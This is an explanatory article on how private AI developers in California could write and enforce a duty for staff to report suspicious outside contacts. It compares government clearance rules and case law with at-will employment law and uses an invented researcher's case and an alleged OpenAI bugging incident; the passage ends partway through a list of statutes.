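# Enforcing contact-reporting duties at private AI firms under at-will employment

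## What backs a contact-reporting duty with and without a security clearance

A contact-reporting duty requires staff to tell their employer's security team about specified contacts with outsiders. Governments impose such duties on their officials and on defence contractors, reasoning that a foreign intelligence service seeking secrets will often start by befriending someone with access to them. Some security advisers now want the companies that build the most capable AI systems to adopt the same rule. These companies also hold valuable secrets, including model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model. A thief who copied the weights could run the model.

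The government can enforce a contact-reporting duty by suspending or revoking a security clearance, the government's decision that a person may see classified information. A private AI firm does not grant clearances, so it cannot revoke them. Its main sanction is dismissal, which is easy to carry out in the United States because most employment there is at-will, meaning that either side may end it at any time for any reason the law does not forbid. It is much less clear whether the prospect of dismissal is enough to make someone report an awkward friendship.

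### An invented case

Nora is a researcher at a private AI developer in San Francisco. She has no security clearance, but her work gives her access to the weights of an unreleased model. At a conference she meets Martin, a foreign citizen who advises technology investors, and they keep in touch by message. He visits the city twice in the next three months, and they have dinner both times. She tells him about her divorce and the debts it left her with. After the second dinner he offers her $5,000 to write a short paper on how companies plan large training runs, and suggests she keep the arrangement to herself. Nora has not answered him, revealed any secrets, or told anyone at work.

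Real approaches can look much like this. In *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence*, Ma (2026) reports the view of Eric O'Neill, a former FBI counterintelligence operative, that an approach rarely opens with a request for company secrets. It may start at a conference, over drinks or on a dating app, and the warning signs include persistent questions about sensitive business and encouragement to keep things quiet. But Martin may just as well be what he seems. Under a contact-reporting duty, Nora would not have to drop him, but she would have to tell the security team about him and let them assess him, since they can check whether he has approached anyone else.

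A reportable contact is any contact that the employer's rule requires staff to report, whether or not it leads to harm. Non-disclosure here means failing to report such a contact and does not refer to confidentiality agreements.

### What the government asks of cleared staff and their employers

Since June 2017, a single directive, Security Executive Agent Directive 3, has governed contact reporting for nearly everyone with access to US classified information, including contractors' staff (Security Executive Agent, 2017). The Director of National Intelligence issued it as the Security Executive Agent.

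If Nora held a clearance, she would not have to report her first conversation with Martin, because Directive 3 exempts limited or casual public contact. Under ODNI's leaflet *Frequently Asked Questions for Employees*, staff need not ask people's citizenship at conferences unless the contact becomes close and continuing. A single lunch with a friend's foreign business partners would not normally be reportable either.

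The friendship would have to be reported. Cleared staff must report a continuing association with a foreign national that involves affection, personal obligation or intimacy, and also any contact in which personal information changes hands. Read literally, the second requirement covers a great many contacts, so the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which oversees most cleared contractors, narrowed it in a 2021 letter. Jones quotes the test in *The Exact Reporting Threshold for a Foreign Contact Under SEAD 3*, a guide for cleared job seekers. The employee must know the foreigner's name and nationality, must have given information that she would not expect or want the general public to have, and must have or expect recurring contact. Nora's talk of her debts over a second dinner probably meets all three conditions. Jones notes that the State Department does not apply the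 second requirement, so the same acquaintance can be reportable in one part of the government and not in another.

Martin's offer might be reportable on other grounds too. Staff with Secret or Top Secret access must report attempts to elicit classified information or other information that the law bars them from disclosing. Those with Top Secret access must also report direct involvement in foreign business, which could well include paid work for Martin's clients.

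If Nora held a clearance, she would have to report before she took part in any of this, or as soon as possible afterwards. Directive 3 sets no deadline in days for reporting contacts. She would give Martin's name, citizenship and occupation, the nature and length of the relationship, and how often they were in touch. After that, she would have to report again only if the relationship changed significantly. Under DCSA's *Report a Security Change, Concern, or Threat*, the staff of defence contractors report to their company's Facility Security Officer, who runs its programme for protecting classified material. DCSA adds that reporting oneself is preferable to being found out.

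The employer also has duties under 32 CFR 117.8, *Reporting requirements*, which applies to contractors. It must tell the federal agency that supervises its security about suspicious contacts, including efforts by anyone, "regardless of nationality", to elicit information from a cleared employee. It must write to the FBI about actual, probable or possible espionage at any of its sites. It must report adverse information about a cleared employee, even one who has since left, but may not pass on rumour or innuendo. Case law going back to 1967 protects it from defamation suits over reports that the rule requires. It must also apply a graduated scale of discipline for security violations and tell the agency what action it took against the person responsible, and whether that person acted deliberately, was negligent or showed a pattern of carelessness.

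Private companies already do much of the front-line enforcement for employees who hold security clearances, but they may not withhold these matters from the government.

### How adjudicators judge a failure to report

Under Directive 3, people who fail to make a required disclosure can face administrative action, up to losing their eligibility for classified work. Government adjudicators make the decision using the Security Executive Agent's *National Security Adjudicative Guidelines* (2017), which cover thirteen areas of concern. Under the guideline on foreign influence, failing to report a foreign association when a rule requires it can disqualify a person, separately from any risk the association itself poses. Under the guideline on personal conduct, a person can be disqualified for deliberately misleading an employer about relevant facts or for breaking a written commitment to an employer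 that was a condition of the job.

Under the same guidelines, prompt compliance with reporting rules counts in the employee's favour when adjudicators weigh the contact itself. If an employee has concealed a fact, correcting the record can also count in their favour, provided they do so promptly, in good faith and before anyone confronts them with the truth. Adjudicators consider the whole person and can respond to a lesser matter with a warning, but they must resolve any doubt in favour of national security.

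The Defense Office of Hearings and Appeals (DOHA) decides contractors' clearance disputes. Its Appeal Board's ruling in *ISCR Case No. 20-02585* (2023) concerns a man in his mid-sixties who had held a clearance since the 1970s. He knew he had to report foreign contacts, because he was an amateur radio operator and had for several years shown his log books to his employer's security staff. He did not tell them that he also used Japanese, Philippine and Chinese dating websites, or that he had sent a total of about $550 to two women in the Philippines. In January 2017 he had lunch with a Chinese woman he had met on one of the sites. A friend of hers, worried about the relationship, forwarded their messages to his company.

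The company's counterintelligence staff interviewed him. He denied having any foreign contacts, then denied having met any of the women in person, and admitted to the lunch only after they reminded him again to be honest and showed him proof of it. The investigators then found receipts for wire transfers in his desk. He admitted to those payments but denied any others. When they told him they would file an adverse report and a government investigation would follow, he admitted to an earlier payment.

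His employer gave him a written warning. The Defense Department refused him a clearance, and the board upheld the refusal in January 2023, six years after the first interview. The judge had found in his favour on the lunch, the money and his later contact with two other women in China, but against him for failing to disclose his foreign associations and for lying to his employer about them.

The guidelines are designed to produce that outcome, but the way it came about should worry a private firm. The company learned of the relationship by luck, from a stranger's tip. When questioned, the man mostly admitted what the company could already prove, and he made his last admission only after it invoked the government. Although a single case cannot establish that the threat of a federal investigation works where an employer's displeasure does not, particularly when the man had already been caught,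 the employer's only contribution to his punishment was a warning letter.

### Why losing a clearance hurts

An employer cannot waive the government's clearance decision, even to keep an employee it values. In the DOHA Appeal Board's *ISCR Case No. 23-00544* (2024), the applicant was a contractor's leading expert in his field, and both the company's security officer and a retired flag officer supported him. In 2018 he had reported about forty suspicious signs about his Chinese girlfriend to the FBI, then left her and took a job with a new employer in another state. When she contacted him again in April 2019, he flew to see her without telling his new employer. The board held that his earlier reports to the FBI and his old company did not satisfy his duty to report to the new one, and it upheld the denial of his clearance.

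His reports had also hurt him. In August 2019, by then married to the woman, he told his security officer that he believed she was a spy. FBI agents barred him from his workspace, the contractor soon dismissed him, and he was out of work for a year. Complete openness does not guarantee a clearance either. In *ISCR Case No. 00-0244* (2001), the DOHA Appeal Board upheld the refusal of a clearance to a consultant who worked openly from an office inside a friendly country's embassy. The contractor that wanted him cleared had supported a waiver.

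Agencies also apply common criteria and must record each determination in government databases, so someone who loses eligibility loses access to every post that requires it, including those at other contractors. Regular questionnaires make concealment harder to sustain. ExecutiveGov reports that contractors' staff under continuous vetting, the automated checking of cleared personnel between full investigations, must now file an updated questionnaire every five years. According to Jones, the long-standing version of that form asks about foreign contacts over the previous seven years. An employee who has concealed a relationship will eventually have to disclose it or give a false answer in writing.

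A false answer on the clearance questionnaire or in an interview with a federal investigator can be a crime. Section 1001 of Title 18 of the US Code makes it an offence to knowingly and wilfully make a materially false statement in a matter within the federal government's jurisdiction, ordinarily punishable by up to five years in prison.

Courts offer little relief to someone who thinks the government made the wrong decision about their clearance. The leading case is *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988). Thomas Egan lost his job as a labourer at a naval refit facility in Washington State when the Navy denied him the clearance that the job required. He went to the Merit Systems Protection Board, which reviews dismissals of federal employees. The Supreme Court held that the board could not examine the substance of the clearance decision while reviewing the dismissal. Justice Harry Blackmun,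 writing for the Court, accepted that a presumption in favour of appellate review might hold in general, but wrote that it "runs aground when it encounters concerns of national security", as quoted in Fed Circuit Blog's *Department of the Navy v. Egan*.

Lower courts have applied similar limits to themselves. In *Dorfmont v. Brown*, which reached the federal appeals court for the western states in 1990, a woman sued on due-process grounds over the revocation of her clearance, and the trial court dismissed the suit because it had no jurisdiction to review the revocation. Goldberg, writing in the *Yale Law Journal*, describes the executive's authority over clearances as "nearly unchecked", but cites the lawyer Kel McClanahan as noting that *Egan* leaves Congress free to provide for fuller review and that at least one appeals judge has doubted whether the ruling bars constitutional claims. Within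 the executive branch, contractors' staff get written reasons, a hearing and an appeal, though they carry the burden of persuasion throughout.

### What a private firm has instead

Nora has no clearance in her actual job, so she doesn't have to report her contact with Martin to the government. Any duty to report it comes from her employer's own rules.

California's Labor Code makes at-will employment the default for any job with no fixed term. If Nora's firm has a contact-reporting duty and she breaks it, the firm can dismiss her without written reasons, a hearing or an outside adjudicator, unless it has promised her otherwise. The Defense Department spent years on the case of the man with the dating profiles. A private employer could dismiss Nora in an afternoon, so it has at least the advantage of speed over the government.

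In most other respects the firm is in a weaker position. It makes the decision itself, and because it competes for scarce researchers, it may prefer to forgive a valuable one. No federal agency will insist that it act. If the firm dismisses Nora, she loses only that job. The dismissal doesn't make her ineligible to work for another AI developer, and no shared register would show that developer why she left. The firm also has no equivalent of *Egan*. If Nora sues and says that the firm's real reason was unlawful, such as her national origin or a complaint that the law protects, a court will examine the firm's motives in a way it would not examine the substance of a clearance decision.

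Without a clearance, the criminal law mostly doesn't apply either. Neither federal nor Californian law makes it a crime merely to hide an acquaintance from a private employer, and an ordinary lie to a company's security team about a dinner is not a false statement to the government. Handing over trade secrets would be a crime. Taking Martin's money could be one too, since California's commercial-bribery statute covers an employee who corruptly accepts outside payment, without the employer's knowledge, in return for using her position for the payer's benefit. Writing a paper from public knowledge would be unlikely to qualify. If the firm calls in the FBI and agents interview Nora, lying to them can be an offence under section 1001, whether or not she has a clearance.

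An AI developer that takes on classified contracts will have some cleared staff, and Directive 3 and the contractor rule apply to them in full. Neither applies to their uncleared colleagues, who may be the ones with access to the weights. Government help with vetting would narrow this gap but not close it, because the firm would know more about its staff but could still impose only a private employer's sanctions.

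### What AI developers have made public

AI companies are spending heavily on counterintelligence in late 2026. According to figures that Reuters compiled from the workforce-data company Revelio Labs, cited by Ma, Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence functions by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. OpenAI had hired 22, up from nine the year before, and Nvidia had hired 16. Most of the salaries are between $200,000 and $500,000. The American Prospect describes an Anthropic posting, at $180,000 to $230,000, for a specialist whose work includes tracking how nation states target the AI sector.

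*AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired former US intelligence staff to look for "internal risk" among its own employees. Anthropic told the newspaper that it runs strict personnel vetting, access controls and insider-risk monitoring. It also warned investors, in the filing before its stock-market listing, that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they join, which is close to Nora's situation.

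Training has moved in the same direction. The Korea Daily's *Silicon Valley* (2026), drawing on *The Wall Street Journal*, describes OpenAI security briefings that use historical cases of Russian attempts to entrap American diplomats. Operatives sent women with champagne to hotel rooms and later tried other women and men. An employee who has attended one of these briefings should be better at recognising Martin. She would have to tell someone about him only if a rule required it, and none of these journalists reports that an AI developer has such a rule or what the penalty for breaking it would be.

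The industry's published guidance has the same gap. The Frontier Model Forum's *Issue Brief* on security practices, which draws on member companies' publications and talks with their security experts, recommends limiting each employee's access, logging and monitoring user behaviour, and training staff about insider threats. Its recommendations do not include a duty to report outside contacts. Firms may well have such duties in unpublished codes of conduct, but no AI developer is publicly known to have set out a contact-reporting duty with stated penalties for failing to report.

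## Writing the duty and proving a breach

A firm that wants a contact-reporting duty has no published industry model to copy. It could dismiss Nora without a written rule, but having one lets staff know what to report. It also gives the firm a lawful reason for the dismissal to show a court, and a basis for lesser penalties.

A firm with a reporting duty can act before anyone has stolen anything. Lyons (2026), in *Written Testimony Before the Senate Judiciary Committee*, complained that American law punishes the theft of a trade secret but not the recruitment that leads up to it. Tom Lyons is a former CIA officer who co-founded the 2430 Group, which helps companies counter economic espionage. He asked Congress to make it a crime to take money from designated foreign organisations, partly to give employers "the hook needed to terminate employment". A Californian firm can create those grounds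 itself by requiring staff to report such offers. It can then dismiss someone for hiding one, whether or not the offer was legal.

### What each document has to contain

The offer letter should say that employment is at-will, and the employee should sign it. The Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2403. Breach of Employment Contract* (2025), a standard jury instruction, lets jurors infer a promise to dismiss only for good cause from the employer's policies, its assurances and the employee's length of service. Most courts applying California law have held that a signed at-will term defeats that inference. The letter should also make compliance with the firm's security policies a condition of the job.

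A confidentiality and inventions agreement protects the firm's information and assigns the employee's inventions to the firm. Nora has revealed nothing, so she has not broken the usual version. To cover her case, the agreement would also have to require her to report any attempt to obtain the firm's confidential information and to cooperate if the firm investigates.

The duty belongs in the code of conduct, which should define a reportable contact, name the team that receives reports, set a deadline and state the possible penalties. The firm should avoid promising a fixed sequence of warnings, because jurors can treat personnel policies as evidence that it promised to fire employees only for good cause. A handbook statement that employment remains at-will helps, but the Judicial Council quotes a California Supreme Court ruling that such disclaimers do not settle every case.

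Martin's $5,000 would also fall under a conflict-of-interest policy that covers paid outside work as well as shareholdings and second jobs. The policy should tie each kind of relationship to a real risk to the firm. IBM lost *Rulon-Miller v. IBM* after dismissing an employee over a romance with a competitor's employee. According to the law-firm guide *Elements of Employer's Breach of Implied Covenant of Good Faith*, IBM lost because it did not honestly believe that the romance was a conflict. One report should satisfy both the policy and the code, so that nobody breaks one rule by using the other's form.

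The equity plan matters because AI developers pay partly in shares. Failing to report a contact will affect Nora's shares only if the plan's definition of "cause" covers it.

The last document is the yearly certification, which should ask about facts. A form that says "I have complied with the code of conduct" is weak evidence, since Nora could sign it honestly after misreading the code. A better form asks whether, in the past year, anyone outside the firm has offered her paid work connected with her job, and leaves room for details and doubts. The firm can ask more of people with more access. Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* suggests a detailed questionnaire for the most sensitive roles and only basic screening for most staff.

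### Why a false certification is easier to punish than silence

Suppose the firm learns of Martin's offer in March. If Nora has kept quiet, the firm needs to show that she knew the rule, that the offer fell within it and that the deadline had passed. She might reply that she thought the offer was a joke, or that she was still deciding what to do. The firm has no statement from her that contradicts either explanation.

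Suppose that in January, after the second dinner, she signed a form asking about offers of paid work and ticked "no". The firm can show that she read the question on a known date and gave an untrue answer. She could still say that she forgot, but few people forget an unanswered offer of $5,000. The firm can dismiss her for dishonesty without arguing about how dangerous Martin was. In the case of the man with the dating profiles, the judge similarly excused the lunch and the payments but not the lies.

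A badly timed certification form can also prolong what would have been a short delay in reporting, because someone who has signed a false answer must admit to it in order to report the contact later.

### Adding the duty for existing staff

A California employer can usually change the future terms of at-will employment by giving notice. In *Asmus v. Pacific Bell* (2000), the California Supreme Court allowed a company to end a job-security policy for its managers after reasonable notice, without reducing benefits they had already earned. The managers accepted the new terms by continuing to work.

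A firm could introduce a contact-reporting duty in the same way, but it should still collect signatures, because a signed page is the simplest proof that an employee knew the rule. Staff with fixed terms or individually negotiated contracts would have to agree to an amendment. If a union represents the staff, the firm would normally have to bargain with it first.

Nora's dinners with Martin may have taken place before the rule existed. If so, it would be unfair to punish her for not reporting them at the time, but the firm can require everyone to declare, by a set date, any contact from the past year that the new rule would cover. If she doesn't declare the dinners by that date, she has broken the new rule.

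### A sample clause, tested on Nora

A short version of the duty might read as follows.

> Tell the security team within five working days if anyone outside the company:
>
> - asks you for non-public information about our models, staff or security;
> - offers you money, gifts, travel or outside work that would draw on what you know from your job;
> - asks you to hide dealings connected with your work; or
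> - contacts you more than once and, as far as you know or suspect, acts for a foreign government.
>
> Report the contact even if you refused or nothing came of it. You do not have to report job offers from other companies, or dealings with a lawyer, a trade union, the police or a regulator. If you do not report, or you knowingly give a false answer when we ask about contacts, we may discipline or dismiss you. Your employment remains at-will.

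Under this clause Nora has nothing to report after the conference, the messages or the first dinner, but she does after the second dinner. She might argue that the offer did not draw on her job because a paper on planning training runs would use only public knowledge. But Martin also suggested that she keep the arrangement to herself, and the arrangement plainly concerns her work. If he made the offer on a Monday, she has until the following Monday to report it, and until then her silence is not a breach. Without a deadline, she and the firm could argue about whether she was late.

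The clause refers to hiding dealings connected with work because a broader version would make Nora report a married lover who wanted discretion.

Its main weakness is that it starts late. By the second dinner Martin already knows about the divorce and the debts, and a counterintelligence team would have liked to hear about him sooner. A private firm could cover the friendship itself by copying Directive 3 and making staff report every close, continuing relationship with a foreign national, but it would receive an enormous number of reports. Just Security cites an estimate by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology that, in July 2023, about 70 per cent of leading AI researchers in the United States were foreign-born or had studied abroad. Many of them would have to report their parents and oldest friends. The firm would also invite claims of national-origin discrimination. For most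 staff, it seems better to define a reportable contact by what the outsider does, and to ask broader questions only of the few who can copy the weights.

### How a breach comes to light

A colleague may notice first. Martin might make the same offer to another researcher, who reports it and mentions that Martin knows Nora. A tip can also come from outside the firm, as in the dating-profile case.

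Company logs are of limited help in proving a breach. They can show which files Nora opened, what she copied and when she entered the building, but not a conversation on her own phone. They may reveal what a contact led to, such as a large download. Nora has taken nothing, so her logs would look normal. An employee who knows how little the firm can see may consider that when deciding whether to report.

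The FBI might know about Martin from its own inquiry and warn the firm. If the FBI will not say how it knows, the firm cannot fully put its suspicion to Nora. Or the firm may learn of a contact only when prosecutors describe it in court after an arrest, by which time the harm may already have happened.

### The recording device at OpenAI

On or about 30 September 2026, OpenAI staff found an audio recorder in a USB port behind the television in an executive conference room in San Francisco, according to the Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and encrypted its contents. OpenAI determined that it had been there since about 28 September. The company found the device before the public heard anything about foreign contacts.

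OpenAI said it used its own AI models to trace the device's origin and identify the employee who had planted it, then referred the matter to the FBI, according to ABC News' *OpenAI employee accused of planting a bug* (2026). The suspect was Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi engineer who had joined the product team in July 2025. According to the complaint, cameras had recorded him on several dates near the room, which he had no authority to enter. An FBI affidavit alleges that a hidden camera also filmed him checking the device. Federal agents arrested him on 9 October, and OpenAI dismissed him the same day. The company said it had no indication that he had improperly accessed model weights, source code or customer data.

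The alleged Saudi contacts became public later, when prosecutors argued against his release. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) describes an 18 October filing in which prosecutors allege he was in frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family who had tried several times to recruit him for an AI initiative in Saudi Arabia. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Engineer Ordered Held Pending Trial* (2026), summarising a report in *WIRED*, adds that the two allegedly exchanged WhatsApp messages throughout 2025 and 2026. In May 2026, according to the filing, the royal wrote that Saudi Arabia needed him more than the United States did. He allegedly answered "100", which prosecutors take to mean he agreed.

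Other allegations concern OpenAI's own information. According to a court filing, Alfozan used an internal AI tool to look for documents about executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and to find out who was likely to meet Saudi ministers (AsiaOne, *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say*, 2026). Prosecutors also say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026).

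Alfozan pleaded not guilty on 6 November. He faces a single count of intercepting oral communications, with a maximum of five years in prison and a $250,000 fine, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (2026), a Chinese news site's account of reporting by *The Wall Street Journal*. The October complaint did not allege spying, and prosecutors left open the possibility that he wanted the recordings to further his own business prospects. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character", according to Forlini (2026) in *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'*. Prosecutors say that a Saudi military official booked flights for Alfozan's wife and son after the arrest. The defence says that the official is his wife's brother-in-law and that she left over a visa problem. A judge kept Alfozan in custody in October as a flight risk, but he was out on bond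 by 25 November, according to Combs (2026) in *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond*.

No contact-reporting duty is publicly known to have applied to him. The charge concerns the device, so the prosecution does not depend on whether he should have told OpenAI about the royal. Under the sample clause, he would have had to report the messages if he knew or suspected that the royal was acting for the Saudi government, which he might dispute. If the allegations are true, he would have been very unlikely to report the messages anyway. A duty could have helped only if OpenAI had learned of the messages some other way and acted on his failure to report them before anyone planted a recorder.

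### How a firm investigates

If Nora's firm hears about Martin, it should copy the relevant records before she learns of the inquiry, including the access logs, the contents of her work laptop, her signed certifications and her training record. The firm should note who collected each item and when. A signed policy saying that the firm may inspect its own devices will weaken any later privacy complaint. California's Labor Code generally bars employers from asking for messages or passwords from employees' personal accounts, but an employer may ask for messages that it reasonably believes are relevant to a misconduct investigation.

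The firm then has to decide when to pause Nora's access to the weights. Pausing it immediately, on full pay, protects the model but alerts her. Waiting can produce better evidence. In the OpenAI case, a surveillance still of Alfozan looking behind the television is captioned 5 October, five days after the company found the recorder. Waiting is much riskier when model weights are at stake, because a thief needs to copy them only once. The firm could narrow Nora's access on a routine pretext while it gathers records, but it should not leave her able to copy the weights just to see what she does.

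It makes sense to begin the interview with open questions. If the investigators show Nora the evidence first, she may admit only what they can already prove, as the man with the dating profiles did. After the open questions, they should tell her exactly what they think she failed to report and listen to her answer. She may have told her manager, believing that was enough, or have evidence that Martin withdrew the offer. The investigators need her consent to record the conversation, since secretly recording a confidential conversation is a crime in California.

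Someone other than the investigator should make the decision and write down the reasons. The findings should distinguish between ignorance of the rule, late reporting, and lying, because they deserve different penalties.

### When a firm must show good cause

The leading authority on such investigations in California is the state Supreme Court's *Cotran v. Rollins Hudig Hall Internat., Inc.* (1998). Ralph Cotran was a senior vice-president at an insurance brokerage when two women at the firm accused him of sexual harassment in 1993. The firm told him about the accusations, suspended him and interviewed 21 people who had worked with him, including five at his request. It concluded that the harassment had more likely than not occurred and dismissed him. At trial he testified that he had had affairs with both women. The jury found that he had not done what the firm accused him of, and put his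 lost pay at $1.78 million.

The Supreme Court held that the trial judge had asked the jury the wrong question. Where an employer has impliedly promised to dismiss only for good cause, the jury should decide whether the employer, acting in good faith and after an appropriate investigation, had reasonable grounds for believing that the misconduct happened. The employer does not have to prove that it did. An adequate investigation includes telling the employee about the alleged misconduct and giving them a chance to respond. Justice Stanley Mosk, who agreed with the result, added that "a charade of due process" would not be enough.

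This standard suits a firm investigating a suspicious contact because the evidence will often be incomplete. If it applied to Nora, the firm would not have to prove what Martin said at dinner, as long as it had heard Nora's account and had good reason to believe a witness's. Justice Joyce Kennard, dissenting in part, objected that an innocent employee could lose both job and reputation with no remedy. She would generally have required proof of the misconduct, but limited the damages if the employer offered reinstatement. Her concern is especially relevant here because a researcher dismissed over a suspected foreign approach may struggle to find another job in AI.

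Later cases suggest that the investigation need not be flawless. In *Silva v. Lucky Stores, Inc.* (1998), a supermarket chain had dismissed a long-serving store manager after a month-long inquiry into harassment complaints, and the California Court of Appeal upheld a pretrial judgment for the chain. Seyfarth's *Cal-Peculiarities 2025 Edition* (2025), an employment-law guide from a firm that advises employers, quotes the court's view that the investigation "was not perfect" but appropriate. The guide warns, however, that employers' apparent freedom under the good-cause standard may be "more nominal than real" once a jury weighs the employee's interests against theirs.

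Most at-will staff cannot invoke *Cotran*, because it applies only if the employer has promised to dismiss only for good cause. If Nora signed an at-will offer letter, she usually cannot show that the firm implied such a promise. She also cannot avoid this problem by arguing that the firm acted in bad faith. The Judicial Council of California tells judges not to give the instruction on the implied duty of good faith if the employee's only complaint is that the firm ended an at-will contract.

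Senior staff are more likely to have an express promise that they will be dismissed only for good cause. The Supreme Court noted in *Cotran* that such a promise might call for a different standard, depending on its wording. Under the Judicial Council of California's *CACI No. 2404. Breach of Employment Contract*, judges should likewise adapt the usual instruction if a written agreement defines good cause. A contract that allows dismissal if the executive "has failed to report" a contact may therefore require the firm to prove the failure. A contract that allows dismissal if the firm reasonably believes, after an investigation, that the executive failed to report should be easier to satisfy. A promise of severance pay unless the firm dismisses for misconduct does not by itself end at-will employment, but the firm may still have to prove the misconduct to avoid paying.

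Even with ordinary at-will staff, the firm would be wise to follow the *Cotran* steps. Nora may allege that the firm used Martin as an excuse to dismiss her for an unlawful reason, and a careless inquiry would help her case. The Daily Journal, a legal newspaper, describes *Mendoza*, in which an employer dismissed two employees, one of them the complainant, who had given conflicting accounts of inappropriate conduct. The appeal court ordered a new trial because of a faulty jury instruction, but also thought jurors could infer from the poor investigation that the employer did not care about the truth. A fair inquiry also helps security, because dismissing the wrong person leaves the real source at work.

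### Polygraphs

The US government polygraphs some of the people it trusts with secrets, but the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 restricts most private employers. They may not require, request or even suggest a lie-detector test, or punish someone for refusing one, unless an exception applies.

One exception covers an ongoing investigation into economic loss or injury to the business, such as theft or industrial espionage. The employee must have had access to the property in question, and the employer must reasonably suspect that the employee was involved. Before the test, the employer must give the employee a written statement describing the incident and the basis for the suspicion. The employer cannot dismiss anyone for failing or refusing the test without other supporting evidence. The exception allows only polygraphs, not voice-stress analysers or similar devices.

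Nora's silence about Martin would not qualify, because the firm has lost nothing. An incident in which someone copied the weights and the logs pointed to her account probably would. Even then, California's Labor Code forbids employers to make a polygraph a condition of keeping a job. The firm could only ask her to take one, after telling her in writing that she may refuse. In practice, a Californian AI developer can't rely on polygraphs to enforce a contact-reporting duty.

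### Background checks and the complaint to the Senate

California's Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act (ICRAA) applies when an employer hires an outside agency to report on someone's character, reputation or way of life. For routine checks, the employer must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, obtain the person's authorisation and offer a copy of the report.

In his April 2026 testimony, Lyons argued that the act in effect prevents companies from checking staff for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment should not go to the person it is about. He asked Congress to override the act. His concern has some merit. A report on Nora might reveal that another employee had named Martin, or she might pass it to Martin's employers, who would learn what the firm knew about them.

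But the act does not forbid the checks, and Lyons's complaint is strongest for routine screening of job candidates and existing staff. The advance disclosure and authorisation rules do not apply when an employer commissions a report to investigate suspected misconduct by an employee. If Nora's firm had evidence that she had hidden Martin's offer, it could hire investigators without asking her first, although she might be able to see their file later. The firm's own security staff can also interview her and her colleagues without commissioning a report from an agency. If they collect public records about her themselves, the act generally entitles her to copies, but the firm may withhold them until a misconduct investigation is over.

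Just Security proposes a narrower override, limited to the act's procedural requirements and to defined sensitive roles in AI. It also suggests that the government could do some of the vetting itself, since a June 2026 presidential memorandum says partnerships with AI companies may include help with personnel vetting. The government would keep the sensitive information and give the firm only a recommendation about the employee's access. That would protect sources, but if the recommendation went against Nora, the firm would not know enough to explain it to her or judge whether it was right.

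## Dismissal and what it leaves undone

Suppose Nora admits in the interview that Martin had already offered her the money when she ticked "no" on the January form. Her firm can dismiss her that day, and in most cases California law will not stop it.

### How at-will dismissal works

*Section 2922* of the California Labor Code (2024) contains the state's at-will rule. The California Supreme Court held in *Guz v. Bechtel National, Inc* (2000) that an employer may use the rule "peremptorily, arbitrarily, or inconsistently". The firm could dismiss Nora without ever mentioning Martin.

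The firm probably could not stay silent about its reasons if a dismissed employee sued and alleged an unlawful motive. The California Chamber of Commerce warns employers in *May I fire someone based on at-will status?* that at-will status alone does not protect them against most wrongful-termination suits.

In discrimination cases, California judges use a three-stage test from a 1973 US Supreme Court ruling. If Nora had been born in Martin's country, she would first have to show that she was good at her job and lost it in circumstances that suggest bias. The firm would then have to give a lawful reason for dismissing her, such as her false answer on the form. To win, she would need evidence that this reason was a pretext for discrimination, for example that an American-born colleague had hidden a similar offer and kept his job.

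John Guz lost his age discrimination claim against Bechtel, an engineering company. He was 49 when Bechtel closed his six-person unit and kept only the unit's two youngest members. But Bechtel explained each decision by cost or skills, an older employee took over most of Guz's work, and Guz largely conceded that the explanations were true.

A firm that records a false reason for a dismissal faces greater legal risk. If Nora's firm writes "poor performance" in her file to avoid discussing espionage, her good reviews will contradict it, and she can ask a jury to consider why the firm lied.

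### Promises that limit dismissal

An employer can unintentionally give up some of its freedom to dismiss employees. Daniel Foley, the plaintiff in *Foley v. Interactive Data Corp* (1988), had worked for a computer-services company for nearly seven years and ran its Los Angeles branch. The company dismissed him two days after paying him a merit bonus. He alleged that managers had repeatedly assured him his job was safe while he performed well, and that written guidelines set out seven steps to follow before dismissing anyone. The California Supreme Court held that these facts, if he proved them, could amount to an implied promise to dismiss him only for good cause.

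*Guz* narrowed this exception. Long service, pay rises and good reviews do not create such a promise on their own, but written policies can. Bechtel's policy stated that it could end anyone's employment at its option, but also that it could dismiss poor performers "provided" it had warned them and given them a chance to improve. The court thought a jury could find that Bechtel had bound itself to its specific procedures despite the general disclaimer.

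The same could happen with a contact-reporting duty. If the code of conduct promises an interview before any decision, or no punishment for a first late report, Nora may be able to enforce that promise, but she could recover only contract damages, mostly lost pay.

### Dismissals that offend public policy

Damages can be much larger when a dismissal violates a fundamental public policy. The leading case is the California Supreme Court's *Tameny v. Atlantic Richfield Co* (1980). Gordon Tameny, who dealt with the oil company's service stations, alleged that it dismissed him after 15 years because he refused to help fix petrol prices. The company's records gave the reason as incompetence, and it argued that he could sue only for breach of contract. The court allowed him to sue in tort, the law of civil wrongs, which made punitive damages possible. An at-will clause does not remove the duty not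 to dismiss someone on such grounds, because the law imposes that duty on every employer.

The policy must come from the constitution or a statute and benefit the public, among other conditions. It is hard to think of one that protects Nora's decision to hide an offer of money.

Foley also made a public-policy claim, and the reason it failed should worry anyone who wants staff to report contacts. He had learned that the FBI was investigating his new supervisor for embezzling from a previous employer, and he told a vice-president because he believed the company would want to know. The vice-president told him to forget it, and about two months later the supervisor gave him the choice of resigning or being fired. The California Supreme Court held that forcing him out did not violate public policy, because a duty to inform an employer does not protect the public when it serves only the employer's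 private interest.

A contact-reporting duty could easily fall into that category. If Nora had told the security team about Martin the next morning, and the firm had fired her as a risk, *Tameny* would probably not have helped her. California's whistleblower statute might have, but only if she reasonably believed she was reporting a breach of the law, such as attempted bribery.

### Reasons that statutes forbid

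Several statutes protect an employee whatever her contract provides.

- The Fair Employment and Housing Act, California's main discrimination law, forbids dismissal because of characteristics that include national origin, race, sex and age.
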